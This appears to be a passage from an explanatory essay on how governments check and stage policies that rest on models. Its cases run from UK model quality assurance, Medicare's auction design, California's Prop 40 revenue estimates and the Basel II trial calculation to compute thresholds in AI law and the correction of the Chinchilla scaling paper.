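The government responded with a review of all its important models, led by Nicholas Macpherson, the Treasury's top official. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 business-critical models. Every one had been either tested by its developers or peer reviewed in some form, but only about a third had been formally audited. Departments had published very few of the models.

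Macpherson's team made eight recommendations, including that each model should have one named senior owner and that advice to ministers should say what checks analysts had done. Departments should also confirm in their annual reports that they had a proper system of checks. They should explicitly admit when lack of time had prevented checks. The team also considered incentives. One public body it interviewed considered quality assurance when deciding promotions, and a private firm did so when deciding bonuses.

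The detailed guidance, the AQuA Book, followed in 2015. The current edition, which the Government Analysis Function dates to 1 July 2025, adds advice on AI and other "black box" models, on models shared by several teams, and on publishing models. It states that the analyst and the assurer "shall be independent", where "shall" marks a requirement with no exceptions. How independent they must be depends on the importance and complexity of the work, so an immediate colleague may qualify as the assurer.

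Compliance has been patchy. Brecknell (2015) reports in *Department for Transport has learned lessons from West Coast rail debacle* that a 2015 audit found the department had "largely addressed" its problems with management and oversight. But when the National Audit Office looked across government in 2022, it found that the second analyst who checked a model usually worked in the same team as the first. Nine of 17 departments had published a list of their critical models since 2013, and only four had updated it since January 2017. The auditors could not identify any single body responsible for making departments follow the guidance.

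In 2023 the Department for Education's quality assurance missed an underestimate of pupil numbers, and the department announced school budgets for the following year that would have cost about £370 million too much. It corrected the figures before the school year began and published an independent review, which guidance from the Government Analysis Function now cites as an example of openness. The same guidance describes a better arrangement at the tax authority, where a small separate team, with nothing to lose by finding fault with a colleague's project, reviews a sample of important models from across the department.

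US bank regulators tried to ensure that model reviewers had a reason to object. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", and said that this depends on "incentives, competence, and influence". Nine months later, JPMorgan's review group approved the faulty VaR model that the bank's investment office was pressing for. The bank had the required reviewers, but they had more to gain from approving the model.

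Regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. The definition of effective challenge in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* no longer includes incentives, though the text still mentions conflicts of interest. The 2011 letter called for reviewing each model at least once a year, but the new text leaves the timing to the bank.

Effective challenge is now only advice. Examiners will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI before deciding what to do about it.

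### Duty to answer: Medicare's equipment auction

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays for equipment such as wheelchairs and oxygen machines. It long used a fixed price list and often paid far more than the market price. In 2003 Congress told it to hold auctions instead. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, chose an unusual design. It ranked suppliers by their bids and accepted the lowest bidders until the winners could together meet expected demand. It then offered every winner the median of the winning bids. A winner who disliked the price could turn down the contract without penalty, so the bids were not binding.

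In a hypothetical Medicare auction for 300 wheelchairs, five suppliers can provide 100 each, at a cost per chair of $80 for A, $90 for B, $100 for C, $110 for D and $120 for E. If they all bid their costs, A, B and C win and the price is $90. C would lose $10 on every chair, so it declines, and Medicare gets 200 chairs.

Now suppose E bids $10. It is certain to win, and it risks nothing because it can decline the contract later. The winners are E, A and B, and their median bid is $80. E and B decline, which leaves Medicare with 100 chairs from A, the only winner that can break even at that price. If all five suppliers reason as E did, the price falls to $10 and no one delivers any chairs.

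In a standard design, bids are binding and every winner receives the lowest losing bid:

| Pricing rule | Bids | Winners | Price | Chairs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median winning bid, not binding | All bid their costs | A, B, C | $90 | 200 |
| Median winning bid, not binding | E bids $10, others their costs | E, A, B | $80 | 100 |
| Lowest losing bid, binding | All bid their costs | A, B, C | $110 | 300 |

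Under the standard rule, a supplier has no reason to bid anything but its cost, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it is paid. The only contracts it could gain by bidding below cost would lose it money.

The flaw in CMS's rule is a feedback error that anyone who knew auction theory could have predicted. On 26 September 2010, 167 auction experts explained it in a letter to the chairman of the House subcommittee on health. Peter Cramton, an economist at the University of Maryland, organised the letter. The experts supported competitive bidding but objected to the median price and the non-binding bids. They also criticised CMS's secrecy about how it ran the auction, and the formula that combined each supplier's bids on many products into one score, because suppliers could exploit errors in its weights.

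CMS had already collected the bids for nine metropolitan areas, and the new prices took effect there as planned on 1 January 2011. More than 240 experts wrote to President Obama that June, also without success. Charles Plott and two colleagues at the California Institute of Technology then tested the rule in the laboratory, giving volunteers made-up costs and paying them according to their profits. Under the CMS rule, people bid below cost, winners refused to supply the goods, and demand often went unmet. A standard auction with similar volunteers came close to the efficient result. The study appeared in 2012, a year before CMS extended the programme to 91 more areas.

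CMS had a legal duty to respond to comments when it wrote the rule in 2007, and it defended the median as representative of the winning bids. But a US agency can usually meet that duty with a few paragraphs of explanation. Nobody could make CMS run an experiment or say what evidence would change its mind. The academics who wrote to the Basel Committee about VaR in 2001 had similarly little power over the Committee.

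CMS also had reasonable evidence in its defence. Prices fell by about a third in the first nine areas and by more in the later ones, most winning bidders accepted their contracts, and the agency's monitoring found little harm to patients. The economists Hui Ding, Mark Duggan and Amanda Starc later found that the programme cut the price of sleep apnoea machines by about 45% and the number supplied by only about 4%, with most of that reduction among patients with a weaker medical need.

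The auction's critics had therefore found a real fault but overestimated the damage. CMS signed up more suppliers than it needed, which probably helped because others could fill in when one refused. It could also reject bids that looked too low to be genuine. The median is still not a good rule, since a standard auction could have saved money without these safeguards.

Congress and then CMS reformed the bidding. A 2015 law required bidders to post a bond of at least $50,000 for each area, which they could lose if they bid low and then refused the contract. In 2018 CMS replaced the median with the highest winning bid, which would be $100 in the wheelchair example, a price all three winners could accept. But the new rule was not a clear success. In the next round, CMS awarded contracts only for back and knee braces and cancelled the other 13 product categories because the bids would not have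 saved enough.

### Real faults and partisan ones: California's billionaire tax

The people most willing to attack a model often want the policy to fail. Medicare's equipment suppliers, who disliked any kind of competitive bidding, readily quoted the auction experts. In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires. They had to choose between revenue estimates from economists on opposing sides.

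Supporters cited an estimate of about $100 billion by Brian Galle, Emmanuel Saez and colleagues, some of whom had helped to draft the measure. In *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, Jaros and Rauh (2026) put the figure at about $30 billion. Both work at Stanford's Hoover Institution, which generally favours low taxes.

The two estimates start from the same list of fortunes, which *Forbes* magazine compiled, so it is possible to see roughly where they part. California's billionaires had about $2.18 trillion on that list, and 5% of that is $109 billion. Galle and colleagues took off 10% for avoidance, which leaves $98 billion. Jaros and Rauh made larger deductions. If their figure for recent departures applies to the list after they had corrected it, the sums are:

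| Step in Jaros and Rauh's estimate | Revenue left |
|---|---|
| 5% of all the wealth on the list | $109 billion |
| Remove $255 billion held by people who had moved away before 2025 | $96 billion |
| Remove 28.6% for other publicly confirmed departures | $69 billion |
| Allow for wealth the state might be unable to tax, including after lawsuits | about $30 billion |

Some of these deductions deserve more trust than others. Reviewers can check records to see whether anyone on the list had already moved to another state before 2025. If someone had, the $100 billion estimate contains an error, whatever the critics' motives. The later departures are nearly as easy to check, but a billionaire can announce a move and still be a California resident for tax purposes.

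The last deduction is the largest, at about $39 billion, and it depends on a forecast of court rulings. The measure taxed anyone resident on 1 January 2026, months before the vote. California Budget Center's *Billionaire tax explained* describes a legal challenge to that date as likely and its outcome as uncertain. Reasonable lawyers could put the deduction much higher or lower, so it is the number most likely to reflect a preference.

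Jaros and Rauh also subtracted the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. They estimated that the state's billionaires pay $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion of it a year, and concluded that the measure would leave California $38.9 billion worse off. This result is sensitive to how one values the distant future. Suppose the people who left had paid $1.3 billion a year, and that the loss is permanent:

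value of the loss today = annual loss ÷ (discount rate − growth rate of the lost tax)

With a gap of two percentage points between the two rates, the loss is worth $65 billion, more than twice the $30 billion the tax would raise. With a gap of five points, it is worth $26 billion, and the state has a small net gain. Jaros and Rauh found a net loss in 85% of 100,000 simulations, but that is a share of the combinations they chose to simulate, not an 85% probability of a net loss. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40*, a guide for voters, gives a net loss of $25 billion.

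Another problem with using the net figure to decide how to vote is that many of the billionaires had left before 2026 to escape the tax. Proposing the measure lost the state their income tax, and by November a "no" vote could recover it only if they came back. The calculation is therefore more useful as a warning to the next state that considers a wealth tax than as a guide to the choice Californians faced.

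Knowing who paid or employed the economists does not settle their disagreement. It is more useful to ask each critic to name the assumption that is wrong, give the evidence, and say how much the result changes when the assumption is corrected. Even someone who distrusts the critic can check an objection that meets this standard. Jaros and Rauh largely met it, and they published their code, so their opponents could run it with their own assumptions. California also has a neutral reviewer, the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises lawmakers of both parties. The office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars once and then reduce the state's income tax revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars or more a year. That range was too wide to show which camp was right, and the office did not have to assess each disputed assumption.

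Voters rejected the tax, with 53.8% against it when the Associated Press called the result with 83% of votes counted, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). ABC News' *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects* (2026) reports that the main opposition group had raised $333.1 million, and LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The vote is therefore weak evidence about which estimate people believed, and because the tax failed, no tax receipts will ever show which estimate was closer. The union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. By then, tax records should at least show how many of the billionaires said to have left actually did.

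## Staged adoption

Californians had to accept or reject the billionaire tax before the state had collected any of it. Governments can often avoid such a choice by adopting a rule in steps and deciding after each one whether to continue. In one of the best-documented successes, a trial calculation for the Basel II bank capital rules showed US regulators in 2005 that requirements could fall much further than they wanted.

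### Five forms of staging

Suppose the invented city wants to introduce its £4 congestion charge in steps. In a trial calculation, it records number plates for a month and works out what each driver would have paid, but sends no bills. In a pilot, it actually charges drivers, but only on one bridge. In a parallel run, it operates the complete new system, including the final cameras and software, for a year while drivers still pay only the old parking fees. With a cap on early effects, every driver pays from the first day, but the charge is at most £1 for the first year. With an expiry date, the full charge starts at once and ends after two years unless the council renews it.

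| Form | Who must obey the new rule | Errors it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial calculation | Nobody | Calculation errors, implausible assumptions, out-of-scope use | Changes in behaviour |
| Pilot | A few people or places | Assumption errors, feedback errors on a small scale | Effects that appear only when the rule covers everyone |
| Parallel run | Nobody | The same as a trial calculation, plus faults in the working system and results that drift over time | Changes in behaviour |
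| Cap on early effects | Everyone, within limits | Feedback errors in a weak form | Responses that begin only at full strength |
| Expiry date | Everyone | Any error that shows before the date | Slower or rarer errors |

A trial calculation cannot show that drivers will cross the line at ten to seven, because doing so saves them no money until the charge is real. A cap is more useful for limiting the damage from an error than for finding one. Governments can combine these forms or phase in a law's duties one by one, as several AI laws do.

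### The Basel II trial calculation

Under the 1988 Basel accord, a bank needed capital worth 8% of most loans and 4% of ordinary home mortgages, however reliable the borrower. Basel II let large banks use their own estimates of default and loss in the Basel Committee's credit-risk formula. US regulators wanted capital requirements to follow risk more closely, but did not want total required capital to fall materially.

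In October 2004 the four federal banking agencies began their fourth quantitative impact study (QIS-4). They asked banks to calculate the capital they would need for their existing loans under the new rules, and 26 institutions took part. The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reports that the total requirement would have fallen by 15.5% across all the banks and by more than 26% at half of them. The requirement for tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first, would have fallen by more than 31% at half the banks.

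The chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, gave the Senate the range of results across banks. His figures, from Powell (2005), in *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, show how widely the banks differed:

| Type of lending | Change for all banks together | Range across banks |
|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | −74% | −99% to +92% |
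| Other home mortgages | −61% | −99% to −18% |
| Commercial property let for income | −41% | −79% to +30% |
| Companies, banks and governments | −22% | −80% to +56% |
| Credit cards | +66% | −90% to +416% |
| Total requirement | −15% | −47% to +56% |

Some of the extreme figures came from banks that made few loans of that type and estimated their risk very roughly. Banks also have different customers, so their requirements should differ somewhat. To separate these effects from differences in method, the agencies compared the banks' figures for the same loans. For identical corporate loans, the highest requirement was about four times the lowest. For mortgages with the same characteristics, banks reported risk weights from 5% to 80%. The risk weight is the share of a loan that counts towards the 8% requirement, so on a $200,000 mortgage the two extremes give:

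- at 5%: 0.08 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $800 of capital
- at 80%: 0.08 × 0.80 × $200,000 = $12,800 of capital

Banks had chosen different data and methods, many of which the rules allowed. Basel II required banks to estimate how much they would lose on a defaulted loan in a recession, but only a handful had done so.

The agencies disagreed about why the total had fallen. Their joint summary attributed part of the fall to the calm economy of 2004, and estimated that requirements for some types of loan could rise or fall by 20% or more over a business cycle. It left open whether the study had overstated or understated the eventual requirements. The FDIC thought the formulas were too lenient and that the real fall would be larger. The banks had assumed yearly credit losses of 1.28% of their loans, but actual losses had averaged 0.93% over the previous twenty years. With more typical loss estimates,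 the formulas would have required even less capital. This was good evidence that the banks had not been too optimistic by past standards, but those twenty years did not include a nationwide fall in house prices.

### How regulators responded

The agencies postponed their proposed rule in April 2005. The Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Announce Revised Plan for Implementation of Basel II Framework* (2005) set out a new timetable that September. Banks would do a parallel run in 2008, a year later than planned. Their capital requirements could then not fall below 95% of what the old rules required in 2009, 90% in 2010 and 85% in 2011. A bank that needed $10 billion in capital under the old rules and $7 billion under the new ones would have to hold at least $9.5 billion in 2009. The agencies also kept the leverage ratio, a separate and much simpler requirement.

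According to the trade magazine article *US departs from Basel II*, the study's results and domestic political pressure together forced the delay. *The Development of New Basel Capital Accords* (2007), the Senate Banking Committee's record of a November 2005 hearing, shows that pressure. Senator Paul Sarbanes compared the new rules to letting students set their own exam, and warned that models based on recent, calm years might be inadequate in a crisis.

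Regulators at the hearing supported going ahead with the new safeguards. John Dugan, the head of the OCC, argued that more study on paper would achieve little and that "we need to observe live systems in operation". Tarullo (2005), a law professor at Georgetown University, advised the agencies not to proceed until they could explain more convincingly how Basel II would affect capital levels. Dugan was right that many of the banks' systems were unfinished, and only time would fix that. But the agencies could have tested the formulas on paper by recalculating the results with harsher inputs. They had left the formulas' calibration out of the study.

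The international Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drew a different conclusion after reviewing the results of QIS-4 and a later study covering more countries. It announced in *Basel Committee maintains calibration of Basel II Framework* (2006) that it would leave the calibration unchanged.

The final US rule of 2007 made it harder to remove the floors. FDIC chairman Sheila Bair explained in *FDIC approves Basel II* that no bank could leave the floors until the agencies had published a study clearing the new rules or had fixed any defects. An agency that let its banks leave anyway would have to publish its reasons.

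The first eight banking groups did not complete their parallel runs until February 2014, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014). By then they had to meet the minimum under both the new formulas and the ordinary rules, so the formulas could raise a bank's requirement but not lower it below the ordinary one.

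### The leverage ratio

The leverage ratio is a bank's tier 1 capital divided by its total assets, whatever their risk. In 2005 a US bank generally needed at least 4%, and 5% to count as well capitalised. The FDIC used the trial results to work out what would happen without this rule. If the banks held only the tier 1 capital they needed to count as well capitalised under Basel II, 17 of the 26 would fall below 4%, compared with three under the old risk-based rules. Three of the 17 would fall below 2%, a level at which regulators might have to close a bank. Yet according to the formulas, each of those three would have 25% more capital than it needed to survive all but the worst year in a thousand.

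Some of the formulas' supporters had wanted to drop the ratio. American Banker's *Defense of the Leverage Ratio as a Basel Option* quotes Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as calling the two systems "mutually exclusive", and his colleague Susan Bies as saying that the ratio "has got to disappear". But at the Senate hearing, Bies said the Federal Reserve fully supported keeping it.

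The leverage ratio also has a serious weakness, because it may discourage banks from holding safe assets. At the study's average risk weight, a mortgage needed only 1.5% capital under Basel II. A bank holding only such mortgages would still need 4% under the leverage ratio, so it could replace some of them with much riskier loans without raising more capital. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, acknowledged this weakness in *Risk-Based Capital* (2007) but still considered the ratio useful because it is easy to calculate and offers some protection if banks measure their risks incorrectly.

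In my invented city, the equivalent would be a fixed minimum charge that applied whatever the traffic model predicted. This rule is crude, but an error in the model cannot weaken it. US regulators still use the leverage ratio this way, although the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that they have eased it for some banks since 2025. The ratio increasingly requires more capital than the risk-based rules, which critics say defeats the purpose of matching capital to risk.

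### What the trial calculation missed

About two years before the mortgage crisis, QIS-4 showed that required capital for mortgages would fall by more than half. But it did not show that a crisis was coming or how much capital banks would need to survive one. Most banks had no data from a nationwide housing slump, and the agencies did not ask them to simulate one.

The study also recorded no change in the capital required for banks' trading, where Basel II largely kept the existing VaR rule. Bair (2011), in *Financial Regulatory Reform*, told Congress that the largest and most destabilising losses early in the crisis came from this trading. Banks had increasingly moved hard-to-sell assets into their trading books because the capital requirements there were low. A trial calculation that compares a new rule with an old one cannot reveal a fault that both share, and this fault also depended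 on banks changing their behaviour.

Bair claimed that without the US restrictions on Basel II, banks would have entered the crisis with much less capital. The timetable makes this doubtful. *The Basel Accords* (Eubanks 2006) records that the parallel run was originally planned to start in January 2007, so US banks would not have used the new formulas until 2008, after the crisis had begun. Before then, the delay could have raised capital only by stopping banks from running it down in anticipation of the new formulas. The delay probably did more good in 2008 and 2009, when the original plan would have allowed requirements to fall as losses mounted.

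Her evidence for the leverage ratio is stronger. At the end of 2007, shareholders' tangible equity was 6.5% of assets at the ten largest insured banks, which faced the strictest version of the ratio. It was 3.0% at the ten largest bank holding companies and 2.8% at the five largest investment banks, which had been allowed to use their own risk models since 2004. The three groups did different kinds of business, so the leverage ratio cannot explain the whole difference.

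### When a stage is worth its delay

Each stage postpones whatever good the policy would do. A stage is worth its delay if:

chance of a serious flaw × chance the stage reveals it × loss avoided > benefit forgone by waiting

Suppose a new rule has a 20% chance of a serious flaw that would cost £100 million. A two-year pilot has a 50% chance of revealing the flaw if it exists, and waiting costs £5 million in lost benefits. The pilot is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £100 million = £10 million, twice its cost. This assumes the government acts on what it learns. If it ignores half of all bad results, the pilot is worth £5 million and only breaks even. The pilot is also worth less if the government can easily reverse the rule later, because the flaw would then cause a smaller loss.

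Now suppose the flaw shows only in a crisis, and a crisis has a 5% chance of starting in any year. The chance that a two-year pilot includes one is 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%, so the pilot is worth about 0.2 × 0.1 × £100 million = £2 million, less than its £5 million cost. A longer pilot does not help, because each extra year adds at most £1 million in value and costs £2.5 million.

If the possible loss were £1 billion, the same pilot would be worth £20 million, more than it would cost. But it would still miss the flaw nine times out of ten, and officials might treat two years without visible problems as proof that the rule was safe. That result should lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 20% to about 18%.

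For rare disasters, it is usually better to simulate a crisis than to wait for one. The agencies could have asked the 26 banks to repeat their calculations with house prices down by 30%. If a test like this costs £1 million in delay and has a 30% chance of revealing the flaw, it is worth £6 million. A cap or a simple backstop such as the leverage ratio can limit the damage from flaws that the test misses.

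In an emergency, as in the lockdown decision of March 2020, waiting is expensive. If the delay costs £40 million, a pilot worth £10 million is a mistake even though it has a good chance of finding the flaw. The government can instead adopt the policy at once, set an early expiry date, and review it then. If the flaw has a 50% chance of showing by that date, and £60 million of the £100 million loss still lies ahead, the review is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × £60 million = £6 million.

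### Pilots in favourable places

The calculation assumes that pilot results are unbiased, but officials often choose places where the policy is likely to succeed. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 policy experiments that China's central government began between 1980 and 2020. More than 80% of them took place in areas richer than average. Local politicians, whose careers could benefit from the trials, also put extra money and effort into them, which other areas could not match when the policy went national. Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully allow for either problem when it judged the results.

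Suppose a farm subsidy raises incomes by 4% in rich counties and 1% in poor ones, and 30% of people live in rich counties. If nine of ten equally large pilot counties are rich, the pilot shows an average gain of 3.7%. The national gain will be only 1.9%, even though the pilot was measured correctly.

Choosing the pilot areas at random solves most of this problem. When Mexico began paying poor families to send their children to school and to health checks in the late 1990s, it selected 506 villages for an evaluation and randomly assigned 320 of them to receive the payments first. The other 186 joined later, so researchers could compare the two groups in the meantime. Officials may still make a special effort in the pilot villages, but a government can limit this by fixing the budget and staffing at levels it can afford everywhere. Even a biased pilot is informative if it fails, because a policy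 that does not work in a rich area with extra money is unlikely to work elsewhere.

### Effects at full scale

Some effects appear only when a policy covers everyone. In the 1980s Tennessee randomly assigned pupils in 79 schools to small or ordinary classes, and those in small classes learned more. California cut class sizes across the whole state in 1996 and needed thousands of extra teachers. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that smaller classes raised results there, but the influx of inexperienced and uncertified teachers offset part of the gain.

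A temporary trial at full scale can reveal such effects. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth during the trial and mostly returned when it ended, which is good evidence that the charge had caused the fall. The city's voters narrowly approved the charge that September, and it became permanent in 2007. But this approach suits only policies that a government can easily reverse, so it would be hard to use for hiring thousands of teachers. A trial may also miss slower responses, because people may not move house or change jobs for a charge they expect to end in July.

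### Pilots and expiry dates that nobody stops

A pilot also gives some people a reason to want it to continue. When GAO interviewed the largest US banks in 2006, most were already spending heavily on staff and computer systems for Basel II, although the rule was not final. Sarbanes had complained in 2005 that the project was simply "moving down the path". He was partly right, because the trial calculation led regulators to add safeguards but not to reconsider whether banks should estimate their own risks.

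One remedy is to decide in advance which result would stop the policy. The agencies tried this in 2006 by proposing to change the rules if total required capital fell by more than 10%. GAO criticised them for not explaining how they would measure the fall or what they would do about it, and the agencies dropped the limit in July 2007, before any bank had started the parallel run. Such a limit does little if the people it constrains can remove it so easily. A legislature could write the limit into law, or give an outside body the power to decide whether the policy has met it.

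Expiry dates can fail in a similar way, because renewing a law is often easier than reviewing it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of March 2020 gave ministers emergency powers for two years and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep them. MPs debated for 90 minutes before the first vote, then renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24.

An expiry date still gives critics leverage, because the government needs their votes to renew the law. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, several US surveillance powers were about to lapse. Congress renewed most of them but ended the bulk collection. Snowden's disclosures had given critics solid evidence, which they would have lacked at a routine renewal. A law can make it more likely that critics have such evidence by requiring an independent evaluation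 several months before the vote.

The floors in the final Basel II rule were stronger than an ordinary expiry date because they stayed in place by default. Regulators had to publish evidence before they could lower capital requirements further, whereas anyone who wants to end an expiring law has to win a vote against its supporters.

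## Compute thresholds in AI law

The compute thresholds that determine which AI models face safety rules stay in place by default, as the floors under Basel II did. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

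### From parameters to danger

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple formula for estimating the training compute of many large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to learn from the mistake. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

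6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below the US threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the US threshold with the same number of parameters.

A scaling law then links compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The best-known version is:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

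N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. Researchers estimate the other constants from many smaller training runs. With the constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a model trained efficiently with 10^25 FLOP should have a loss of about 1.91, and one trained with 10^26 a loss of about 1.88. Ten times the compute therefore raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from 14.8% to 15.3%. Nobody can tell from this difference whether the larger model could help someone attack a power grid.

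| Link in the argument | How well established |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens to compute | Arithmetic, if the developer reports the inputs correctly |
| Compute to loss | Measured in hundreds of training runs, then extrapolated to larger ones |
| Loss to capability | Measured on benchmarks, but uneven |
| Capability to danger | Mostly assumed |

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives an example of how uneven the third link can be. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps appear only because the tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, regulators would still have reason to worry, since a cyberattack also either works or fails.

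### The error in the Chinchilla paper

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which estimated how best to divide compute between parameters and tokens. They used three methods. Two gave about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used to train the Chinchilla model, but the third, which fitted the formula above, implied about 70.

Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they recovered much of it from a graph. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They fitted the formula to 240 of these points and got about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. They also noticed that the original paper's range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was far too narrow, because such precision would have taken about 600,000 training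 runs.

One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors then confirmed the cause. The team's program averaged the errors across runs when it should have added them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the search for the best constants stopped too early. The paper had also rounded another exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which throws off one term of the prediction by about 13%. Researchers found both calculation errors two years after publication by trying to recreate the paper's results.

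Neither error would have moved a legal threshold. The ratio determines how to spend a given amount of compute, and the law counts only the total. With 10^25 FLOP, the two ratios give:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss under the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 |
| 70 | 154 billion | 10.8 trillion | 1.915 |

The error would have affected a law that used predicted loss. For the first of these models, the original constants predict a loss of 1.841, which is 0.07 too low. That gap is more than twice the improvement that ten times the compute would bring under the corrected formula. EU negotiators had agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, four months before the critique appeared. The error did not affect their threshold because it used compute, a cruder measure.

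Later work supports the 20-to-1 ratio. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts for all 50 listed models differed from the results of a standard formula, by up to 15.2%. They repeated the analysis with three sets of counts, and the ratio stayed near 20.

### Why a crude filter may be enough

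Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the fullest case for using compute to pick which few models, out of thousands, a regulator should examine. Testing capabilities directly would be more accurate, but good tests are expensive and can't be run before a model exists. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use when it reserves the chips, and the company renting them out could confirm the figure. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year.

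Heim and Koessler want the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the choice of safety measures to depend on the test results. A harmless model that crosses the threshold would then be tested but not banned. They also argue that the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it usually gets a weaker, less dangerous model. By contrast, a bank could lower its reported VaR while increasing its worst possible loss.

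### Should the line go up or down?

The best-known critique, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was published in 2024 by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. In one of her examples, much smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, soon outperformed Falcon 180B, a model from 2023. By the Commission's formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the small Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in light regulation, but anyone can check the comparison.

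Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misrepresents how existing laws use thresholds. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, and Hooker would accept thresholds that are updated as the field changes. The two sides still disagree about how long a fixed threshold stays useful.

The Institute for Law & AI's article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, compute would have become 2^(36/9) = 16 times as productive in the three years since EU negotiators agreed on their threshold. A developer could then match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach the same performance halves every 5 to 14 months, which implies a gain of 6 to about 150 times over three years.

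DeepSeek-V3, a well-documented model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, roughly fits the nine-month figure. DeepSeek released it in December 2024, 21 months after the original GPT-4, and it did at least as well as GPT-4 on many benchmarks. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. If training efficiency doubled every nine months, it would have needed about a fifth. Some of the reduction came from training V3 on another DeepSeek model's outputs.

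Meanwhile, the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. If both trends continued until December 2026, the 10^25 line of December 2023 would have to move in opposite directions depending on its purpose:

| Purpose of the line | Equivalent in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Catch models as capable as those it caught in 2023 | 10^25 ÷ 16 ≈ 6 × 10^23 |
| Catch models as close to the frontier as those it caught in 2023 | 10^25 × 4³ ≈ 6 × 10^26 |

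The two answers differ by a factor of a thousand. The AI Act favours the second, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level is not fixed. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2023 does not become safe because better models exist. Raising the threshold makes sense only if experience shows that the older models pose little risk, or if society has learned to defend against them. Heim and Koessler mention both possibilities. Measuring compute more precisely cannot fix this assumption error, because lawmakers have not settled whether the threshold should identify dangerous models or merely the newest ones.

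### Compute after pretraining

The scaling laws describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only this stage, because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. Their advice was soon outdated. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 to reason by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, "at pretraining scale". Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released the next month, took less training compute than the older and weaker GPT-4.5. EU and Californian lawmakers made a better choice by counting later training as well.

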